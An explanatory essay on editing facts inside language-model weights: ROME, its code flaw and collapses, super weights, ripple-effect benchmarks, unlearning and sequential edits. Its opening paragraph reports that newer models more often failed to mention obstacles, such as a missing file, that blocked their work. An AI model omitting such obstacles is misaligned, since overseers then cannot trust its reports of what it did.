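Developers make similar comparisons when they release a new model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

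Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the omissions much less common, so the models can still report obstacles, at least when told to. OpenAI has not published the cause. A new release usually combines many changes, so comparing it with the previous one can reveal a regression without showing which change caused it, or whether the regression was collateral damage at all.

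## Editing one fact in the weights

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for an edit such as Varnel's move to Lille. Newer methods have replaced it, but several build on its formula, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail how it fails.

### Finding a layer

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which processes one token at a time using two grids of weights with a non-linear step between them. Meng and colleagues suspected that models recall facts in these MLPs and developed a test called causal tracing to find which ones matter. The test runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and saves every internal state. The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model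 usually fails to answer "Seattle". The third adds the same noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the answer.

The researchers ran the test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs around the same place recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name. ROME edits one of these MLPs.

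### Writing the new answer

ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, as an associative memory. The key is the vector that reaches $W$ at the end of the subject's name, and the value is $W$'s output for that key. The key represents Varnel but not what is being asked about it, so the model has to use the same value for questions about Varnel's headquarters, founder and products.

To get the key, $k_*$, the program runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Varnel" and averages the numbers that reach $W$. The averaging helps the edit to work in different contexts. To get the new value, $v_*$, the program takes gradient steps on the value itself, without touching any weights, until the model would answer "Lille". A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the model's continuation of "Varnel is a" close to the original, so that Varnel remains a firm. Then the program changes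 $W$ in one step:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the value $W$ gives now. The second determines how much the edit changes the output for every other key. Dividing by the denominator makes $k_*$ retrieve exactly $v_*$.

Meng and colleagues estimated $C$, the summary of the stored keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text. Many updates would make $k_*$ retrieve $v_*$. This one keeps the total squared shift in the answers for the sampled keys as small as possible, like the last row of the three-key table. The total comes to

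$$\frac{\lVert v_* - Wk_*\rVert^2}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

A small total can still include a large shift for one key. Moving the answer by 10 units for a key that appeared once in the sample adds as much to the total as moving it by 0.32 units for a key that appeared 1,000 times. $C$ therefore gives little protection to keys that rarely occur in Wikipedia text, perhaps including many from computer code. It gives none to other facts about Varnel that use the same key, which are protected only by the penalty on "Varnel is a".

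Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine". In 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME almost always made the false answer more probable than the true one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of paraphrased questions. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer made the edits just as reliably, but the true answer was then more probable for similar subjects only 40.4 per cent of the time.

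ROME was meant as a tool for studying how models store facts. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If an edit teaches a model that the firm Varnel is based in Lille, the model may still leave Varnel out when asked which firms are based in Lille.

### When one edit ruins a model

A few edits did almost total damage to the model, which the averages did not show. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, made the CounterFact edits one at a time in three models, restoring the original weights before each edit. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 sentences passed 1,000. GPT-2 XL collapsed in 77 of these separate trials, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21, less than 0.4 per cent of edits in each model. The table shows each model before and after its worst edit. PIQA tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a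 model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The edits looked harmless. One that ruined GPT-J inserted the statement that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Another, in GPT-2 XL, changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It had a perfect locality score, but perplexity rose to 6,275 and the PIQA score fell to 54.6 per cent. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto had a locality score of zero, but left perplexity and the PIQA score almost unchanged.

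Two teams independently found the cause, which was that ROME's public code did not match its published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, showed that the code used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and, in others, the key for the bare prompt with no random text in front, $k_o$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o}$$

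When both keys are the same, the denominator is always positive. When they differ, it can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-weight layer from before, ignoring $C$, suppose the averaged key is (1, 0) and the bare key is (0.01, 1). To raise the answer for the bare key by one unit, the faulty formula adds (100, 0) to the weights. The bare key's answer rises by exactly one unit, so the edit passes a test on that key, but the answer for the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60.

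Yang, Sun and colleagues found much the same in the real models in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024). In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. In GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78. The updates were hundreds of times too large, mainly because of these small denominators, since the numerator was only about twice its usual size.

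The mistake was harmless for most facts, but in nearly all of the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapses, the subject was a single common word at the very start of the prompt. These models calculate each token's state from that token and the ones before it. The first token has nothing before it, and its key is very different from other tokens' keys. The averaged key looks ordinary because it is always calculated with text before the subject. When Yang and colleagues put random text before these subjects, the bare keys began to look ordinary too.

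Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B normally avoid this problem because they add a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the team removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The 21 edits that did ruin Llama 2 had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and the team did not find out why that mattered.

The repair is to use the averaged key everywhere. Yang and colleagues repeated the edits that had caused collapse, and the highest perplexity was 70.7 in GPT-2 XL and 51.8 in GPT-J, compared with 68.8 and 49.0 before editing. But GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in only 5 per cent of cases and GPT-J in 31 per cent, because the test prompts began with the subject and therefore used the bare key. When random text was placed before the subject, both models gave the new answer every time. Gupta and colleagues found that the same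 repair also slightly reduced the side effects of ordinary edits. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the score on similar subjects rose from 75.8 to 80.6 per cent.

So the sudden collapses came from a flaw in the procedure and don't show that writing one fact into a network is inherently likely to wreck it. The flaw went unnoticed for about two years after the code became public, while researchers used it for thousands of edits. A quick perplexity test after each edit would have caught the problem, as would checking the size of the update, since Gupta and colleagues found that the disabling edits stood out clearly by size. The repair doesn't remove ordinary interference, and models edited many times in a row still get gradually worse.

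Someone given an edited model but not told about the edit may also be able to find out what changed. A method from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* infers the new answer from the changed weights alone, with up to 99 per cent accuracy for rank-one edits.

### Why the number of changed weights says little

Every ROME edit to Llama 2 7B changes the same matrix of about 45 million weights. Yang and colleagues compared two of these edits. One left perplexity at 37.25, the same as in the original model, and the other raised it to 7,751. The second edit changed the weights by a much larger amount.

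Changing a single weight can do as much harm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and instead zeroed 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger than the one they kept, average accuracy was still 69.2 per cent. They called such weights "super weights" and found no more than six in any model they examined.

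Super weights sit in the second grid of an MLP, the same kind of grid that ROME edits, and usually in an early layer. The one in Llama-7B amplifies an already large number into a huge one, which passes through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Without this weight, the model gives more probability to very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81 per cent probability, while the damaged model's most likely word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the huge number by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

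Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues had published. They also trained small selections of weights in OLMo-1B and tested the model on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions. The original model scored 60.7 per cent.

| Change to OLMo-1B | Weights affected | Score on ARC-Easy |
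|---|---|---|
| Set super weights to zero | 2 | 27.0% |
| Train only the top-ranked large weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Train only the top-ranked large weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Train random weights in the same kind of grid | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Train with LoRA, which adjusts whole grids through small added ones | All attention weights | 66.9% |

The result for random weights comes from a single run, but the contrast is large. Changing 100 weights reduced the model to guessing, while adjusting every attention weight improved it. This fits the curvature formula, which doesn't include the number of weights.

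It is less clear how common super weights are in newer models. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and saw no effect. But they chose those weights by size alone, and the super weight in Llama-7B is not the largest, so they may have missed the super weights in these models. There is similar evidence for larger components in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs, called experts, for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few critical experts severely degrades the output, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

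### Choosing where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that locating a fact with causal tracing barely helps to predict whether an edit will succeed. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where people usually edit GPT-J, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result for a fact and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

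Those two percentages make the case look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Still, they reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. Meng and colleagues had reported a good match between tracing and editing, but they had compared averages over many facts, and the match did not hold for individual facts.

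Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, adding noise to the subject and using the true answer as the target. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model normally retrieves it. Knowing where a model stores a fact is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work, so engineers have to try different layers and test the results.

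Researchers now use ROME mainly as a baseline for newer methods. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that hardly affect stored facts. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other methods on Llama 3 8B. ROME collapsed at the very start of a long series of edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest of the existing methods.

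Some recent work trains small additions to the model instead of calculating an update. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tried to stop models from recommending software packages that don't exist. ROME isn't well suited to this because the requests have no single subject to serve as a key. The team used gradients to find the grids that most affected the preference for invented names, then trained LoRA additions to those grids. A KL penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original on selected prompts. The rate of invented packages fell by 79.9 per cent on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4 per cent on new ones.

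### Which facts suffer

Even a correctly calculated edit can damage other facts, and those about the same subject are most at risk. Takahashi and colleagues measured this in small models trained from scratch on invented facts, which linked 200 entities through 50 relations. In one version of the data, the facts were spread fairly evenly among the entities. In the other, a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in the real world. After the models had learned about 99 per cent of the facts, the team edited the models with ROME.

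The edits left unchanged more than 99 per cent of facts that had the same relation but a different subject. If Varnel had been one of the entities, an edit to its headquarters would have left almost all other firms' headquarters unchanged. But when asked for other facts about the edited subject, the models still gave the original answer for only 57 per cent in the best case and 17 per cent in the worst, which was a 24-layer model trained on the uneven set.

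The way ROME chooses its key explains most of this difference. In these models the subject always came first, so all facts about it shared exactly the same key, and the edit replaced the value they all depended on. In ordinary language, part of the question can come before the name, as in "The founder of Varnel is", so the key can vary somewhat. Real models may therefore lose fewer of these facts.

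Edits to well-connected subjects did the most damage. In the models trained on the uneven set, a subject's number of connections correlated with the overall loss of accuracy at 0.82 to 0.94. This is probably due in part to well-connected subjects having more facts that an edit can damage. In the evenly spread set, where subjects differed less, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33. Edits that moved the subject's internal representation further also tended to do more harm, except in the 24-layer model trained on the uneven set.

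The damage can reach other subjects too. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, also trained models on artificial facts and found that an edit distorted the internal representations of entities it did not target. The structure of those representations lets a model infer facts it never saw in training, so the distortion harmed reasoning as well as recall. The team found supporting evidence in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

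## Checking the facts connected to an edit

An edit can fail even when the model gives the new answer. The model may still give outdated answers to questions that depend on the new fact, or it may change its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call an edit's consequences for connected facts its ripple effect.

Suppose an engineer takes a model trained in early 2022, when Boris Johnson was Britain's prime minister, and edits it a year later to say that Rishi Sunak holds the office. Some connected answers should now change and others should not:

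| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Where was the British prime minister born? | New York | Southampton |
| Where was Boris Johnson born? | New York | New York |
| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |
| Who was prime minister before the present one? | Theresa May | Liz Truss |

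Suppose an edit changes the United Kingdom's prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The model should stop saying that the prime minister is married to Carrie Johnson, but it should not start saying that Boris Johnson was born in Southampton, which is Sunak's birthplace. The edit could also change the model's answer about the capital, because that is another fact about the edited subject, the United Kingdom. The model's answer about Sunak's predecessor is harder to judge. Liz Truss held the office for seven weeks between Johnson and Sunak, but the edit doesn't mention her, and a model that reasoned only from the edit would probably name Johnson.

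### Six kinds of question

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RippleEdits, which became the most widely used test of ripple effects. The paper reports 5,000 edits, but the three groups it describes add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Edits come with about 19 to 27 questions each on average, all within two steps of the edited fact.

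The questions follow six criteria. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for edits to Llama-7B about popular subjects.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
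| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince has the same mother as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. In the last row, ROME therefore spoiled nearly four-fifths of the correct answers to questions the edit should not have affected.

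They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits, on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Average scores across the three groups of edits ranged from 45 to 63 per cent. For comparison, they left the weights unchanged and began the prompt by telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true. This raised the average from 53 to 82 per cent for Llama-7B and from 63 to 75 per cent for the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. However, ROME scored slightly higher than the prompt on recent facts in GPT-NeoX, at 71.4 per cent compared with 69.9.

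Llama-7B could work out most of the consequences when the prompt included the new fact, which suggests that poor reasoning wasn't the main obstacle. But a prompt is only a partial substitute for an edit, because someone has to supply the fact with every question and the weights still hold the old one.

A tester who looked only for old answers would miss most of the failures. On 200 questions that Llama-7B got wrong after ROME edits, it gave the old answer 20.5 per cent of the time, replied with something like "unknown" 45 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text. ROME's score for logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for random subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more connected facts to update.

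### Questions that chain several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models could combine facts. Its benchmark has 9,218 cases with invented changes and 1,868 with real changes that happened between April 2021 and April 2023. Answering each question requires combining two to four facts.

In one case, two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator is based. Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, where Andrew Stanton's employer, Pixar, is based. The answer is now Beijing, but reaching it also requires knowing that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, a fact neither edit changed.

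GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the chained questions correctly before editing and 7.4 per cent after ROME edits. Yet in 84.6 per cent of cases the edited model could state every fact in the chain when asked about each separately. Letting it write out its reasoning raised its score on the chained questions to 19.9 per cent. The scoring was lenient, because each case had three phrasings of the question and counted as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

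Part of the drop may come from the loss of shortcuts. Text about WALL-E often mentions Pixar, and text about Pixar often mentions Emeryville, so the original model may have answered without working through the chain. Nothing in its training text would connect WALL-E with Beijing.

Both benchmarks and the models in these first experiments are several years old. Researchers still use the questions, and newer weight-editing methods still do badly on them.

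### Why changes reach the wrong facts

A rank-one edit can fail to update connected facts correctly, partly because it gives overlapping keys a fraction of the same change, while a connected fact usually needs a different change. If an edit moves Varnel from Lyon to Lille, its region should change from Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes to Hauts-de-France, but the overlap pushes the answer about its region towards "Lille". Later layers can sometimes turn "Lille" into "Hauts-de-France", but the edit doesn't ensure that they do.

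Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which facts an edit would reach. For the edited fact $x$ and a connected fact $y$, they calculated how the probability of each answer depends on the model's weights, then compared the two gradients:

$$\text{similarity}(x,y)=\frac{g_x\cdot g_y}{\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert g_y\rVert}$$

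As with the gradient term in fine-tuning, high gradient similarity means that a small weight change that helps one answer also helps the other. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, this similarity correlated strongly (up to 0.85) with how well the edit spread to connected facts. The experiment did not establish that similar gradients cause the spread.

A sentence and its negation can have similar gradients. Qin and colleagues edited models to output that Leonardo DiCaprio was a citizen of Syria, then prompted them with "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of". The models again completed the sentence with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, and an edit that made "Syria" more likely in one had almost the same effect in the other.

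When asked which language DiCaprio spoke, the models also tended to answer "Syria" when they should have said "Arabic". For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the gradient of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was. One would expect this error if the edit mainly made the models repeat its answer on related questions.

In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, an edit in one language also had little effect on questions in the other, and the gradient similarities were mostly near zero. The paper's abstract associates all three kinds of failure with low similarity, but the similarities measured for negation were high. A more accurate reading is that similarity predicts whether a change will carry over, regardless of whether it should.

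For facts that ought to stay the same, however, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. An engineer therefore can't use this one measure to predict both leakage and spread.

### Controlling spread and leakage together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, argue that methods should plan for spread and leakage together because both result from the same weight update. They first tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5 per cent of the connected facts that should have changed, but spoiled 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same.

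Leakage was worse when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to the edited key or to one another. The edit spread best to facts that should change when their keys were moderately close. It could spread less well when the keys were very close, probably because the facts needed different new answers and one matrix can't easily give very different outputs for nearly identical keys.

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), therefore chooses new values for the edited fact and its neighbours before it touches the weights. For each fact $i$ that should change, let $k_i$ be its key, $v_i$ the planned value and $o_i^*$ the new answer. JNO makes this total as small as it can:

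$$\sum_i -\ln P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The probability term favors values that produce the right new answers. The term with $\alpha$ keeps each value near its present one, more strictly when $d_i$ is large, meaning that the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of something to preserve. The term with $\beta$ penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, for which $s_{ij}$ is large. If the planned values still don't give the right answers, JNO rejects the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values into the weights with AlphaEdit's projection.

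On 839 popular edits to Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 58 to 73 per cent on three measures of spread, compared with 49 to 69 per cent for the best rival on each. On two measures of preservation, it scored 72 and 64 per cent, compared with 59 and 50 per cent for the best rival. JNO rejected 3.7 per cent of the edits, which largely explains why it made slightly fewer of the requested changes than other methods.

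These scores may overstate how far changes spread on their own. Huang and colleagues gave every method the neighbouring facts during editing, so a method could write some consequences into the model directly. Anyone making a real edit has to find those facts first, and no list will include all of them.

The two problems were also partly separable. Removing the $\alpha$ term lowered the preservation scores by 16 and 19 points but the spread scores by less than 2. Removing the $\beta$ term lowered the spread scores by about 11 points and the preservation scores by 4 or 5.

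The design of the model may matter as much as the editing method. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes edits to a model with an addressable memory whose rows can be rewritten individually. In this model, rewriting one row carried the new fact over to two-step questions about 98 or 99 per cent of the time, but also changed 6 to 30 per cent of the other facts stored in the same part of the memory. Rewriting 320 rows did not carry the new fact over any more often, and it changed 78 to 92 per cent of those other facts.

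Other methods avoid the problem by keeping new facts outside the weights. MeLLo, from Zhong and colleagues, splits a question into steps and checks each answer against a stored list of edits. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of the facts around the edit. A language model removes outdated links from the map and adds new ones, and a separate planning model splits the question into steps. EchoEdit then answers each step both from the map and from the edited fact, and a checker chooses between the answers if they disagree.

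With Llama 3.1 8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6 per cent on MQuAKE's invented changes and 89.4 per cent on its real ones, compared with 7.4 and 43.6 per cent for AlphaEdit. The scores on real changes are weaker evidence of successful editing, because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and may already have learned many facts that changed before April 2023 during its training. On the popular and random parts of RippleEdits, EchoEdit scored about 53 and 54 per cent, compared with about 8 and 9 per cent for AlphaEdit.

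In Huang and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored far higher, between 41 and 63 per cent on the five measures of spread and preservation. The tests differed in model version, scoring and help with neighbouring facts, so EchoEdit and JNO can't be reliably ranked by their published scores.

### Removing a whole topic

Removing an entire topic from a model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, is called unlearning. Some of the connected facts should then go too, while ordinary biology should stay. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the harm as a curve. For all topics at distance $x$ from the removed one, they averaged the loss of accuracy:

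$$R(x)=\text{average}\,\bigl(a_{\text{before}}-a_{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

The test starts from 584 topics in a standard set of questions about biological weapons, with up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each topic, ordered by similarity. A language model wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions from the articles. For influenza B, an article on influenza A is among the nearest, one on herd immunity is a few hundred places down the list, and one on lists of films is beyond place 500.

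Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy loss was greatest close to the removed topic and, for nearly all methods, shrank with distance. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly, whereas GradDiff and TAR caused heavy losses at every distance. All eight methods caused some loss even on distant topics, although earlier tests of the same models on general knowledge had shown little harm. ELM produced nearly the same pattern of loss in four model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

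The models did much worse on the original weapons questions than on new questions about closely related topics. A developer who checked only the original questions could therefore conclude that the dangerous knowledge was gone when much of it remained. The same unlearning run can remove too little of the knowledge close to its target and also damage knowledge of biology that it should have preserved.

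The curve shows a net score, so gains can hide losses. Its measure of distance also reflects similarity of subject, not logical connection. For example, one of the nearest articles to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name.

### When the right answer is undetermined

All these tests work only if somebody knows which answers should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) object that often nobody does. If an edit says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one. Similarly, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. If an edit says the moon is made of cheese, it is hard even to imagine what else would follow, such as whether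 the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

Philosophers call this problem belief revision and have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a solution. Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same new fact because they started with different beliefs. Model editing makes the problem harder because the editing method usually receives only a bare sentence, without context. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and whether someone had moved it. It is also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise or imitates many authors who disagree.

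The objection is strongest against tests built from arbitrary false facts, which include much of RippleEdits and MQuAKE. It is weaker when the answer follows from the question itself. For example, if Sunak is prime minister and is married to Murty, then the prime minister is married to Murty, whatever else is uncertain. A tester can also add missing context, such as the fact that Sunak took over from Truss, and leave out questions that still have no definite answer.

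Hase and colleagues went further and built a world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a model with 83 million weights on about 100,000 facts adapted from Wikidata, a public database. Some facts made others more likely, so that where a person studied affected that person's probable occupation. They then calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit, using the same data. For a person's occupation, the calculation is

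$$P(\text{job})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of people from the new school are politicians, compared with 10 per cent from the old one, and that after the edit the model assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the new school and 5 per cent to the old one. The probability that the person is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5 per cent. Comparing the model's probability with this figure can show whether the edit had the right effect, even when the new fact doesn't guarantee any particular occupation.

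The edited model always gave the new fact correctly, and its answers about other subjects barely changed. But it was right only 1 per cent of the time on connected questions whose most probable answer should have changed. For instance, after an edit stating that the writer Grace Stone Coates was educated at San Salvador University, the model did not change its answer about her occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. It also did not begin to rate the new claim about her education as true. Hase and colleagues note that their model was small and lacked some basic logical abilities, so a larger one might do better.

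## Making many edits in a row

Facts keep going out of date, so anyone who maintains a model by editing it will have to edit it repeatedly. Researchers testing ROME usually restored the original weights before each new edit, and under those conditions most single edits did little measurable harm. If an engineer keeps every edit, the side effects accumulate.

### How small changes add up

The engineer now wants to edit the same two-weight layer, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k_3 = (0, 1)$, so that the answers for $k_1$ and $k_2$ each rise by one unit and the answer for $k_3$ stays the same. The simplest edit for $k_1$ adds (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the answer for $k_2$ by 0.6. The second edit has to raise it by another 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.24, 0.32). The answer for $k_2$ is now right, but the answer for $k_1$ has risen by 1.24 in total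 and the answer for $k_3$ by 0.32. The second edit has partly spoiled the first, even though the engineer calculated it correctly for the model after the first edit. If the engineer had calculated both edits for the original model, the answers for $k_1$ and $k_2$ would each have risen by 1.6.

In a real model, the statistics of the stored keys also go out of date. Editing programs usually estimate them once, from the original weights, but changing one layer alters the keys that reach later layers.

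After $n$ edits, the weights are

$$W_n = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n$$

The damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Suppose 1,000 updates are all the same size. If they are at right angles to one another, together they move the weights about 32 times as far as one update does (the square root of 1,000) and cause 1,000 times the damage. If they all point the same way, they move the weights 1,000 times as far and cause a million times the damage. Real updates probably fall somewhere in between.

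Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, tracked one edited matrix in Llama 3 8B. Under ROME and similar methods, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) grew substantially. So did its condition number, which measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different inputs. They also made 2,000 edits with a later method, RECT, and saved each update. For the same facts, the model's internal states after one update were clearly different from its states after all the updates.

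MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by a rotation, which can't change the matrix's norm or condition number. A random rotation would preserve both and still scramble every answer, so MOSE looks for the rotation that best fits the new facts and a sample of old ones. A growing norm is a useful warning sign, but a model can be damaged even when the norm stays steady.

### Slow decline, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) were among the first to closely track the effects of a long series of edits, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They drew four random samples of 1,000 false facts from CounterFact, with no subject edited twice, and used ROME to write them one by one into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. As the edits accumulated, they tested whether new edits worked, whether earlier edits persisted, and how well the models performed on four language tasks,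 such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases.

For a while nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, its answers about similar subjects got worse, and its scores on the language tasks fell. Checking only the new edits would have missed this damage. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit erased almost all the earlier ones and left the model unable to do the tasks. Soon after, new edits stopped working too. On average, these "disabling edits" changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did.

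The mistake in ROME's public code probably explains many of the sudden collapses, but not the slow decline before them. Gupta and colleagues also saw both phases with MEMIT, whose formula has no denominator that can shrink towards zero in the same way.

Gu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) that methods which change weights overfit to the edited facts, and that this harms the model's general abilities. Their remedy, RECT, takes the update from a method such as ROME or MEMIT, keeps the entries that are largest relative to the weights they change, and sets the rest to zero.

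### Solving many facts together

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published after ROME, avoids some of this interference by calculating many edits at once. Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$, their new values in $V_1$, and a sample of keys from ordinary text in $K_0$. The update is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

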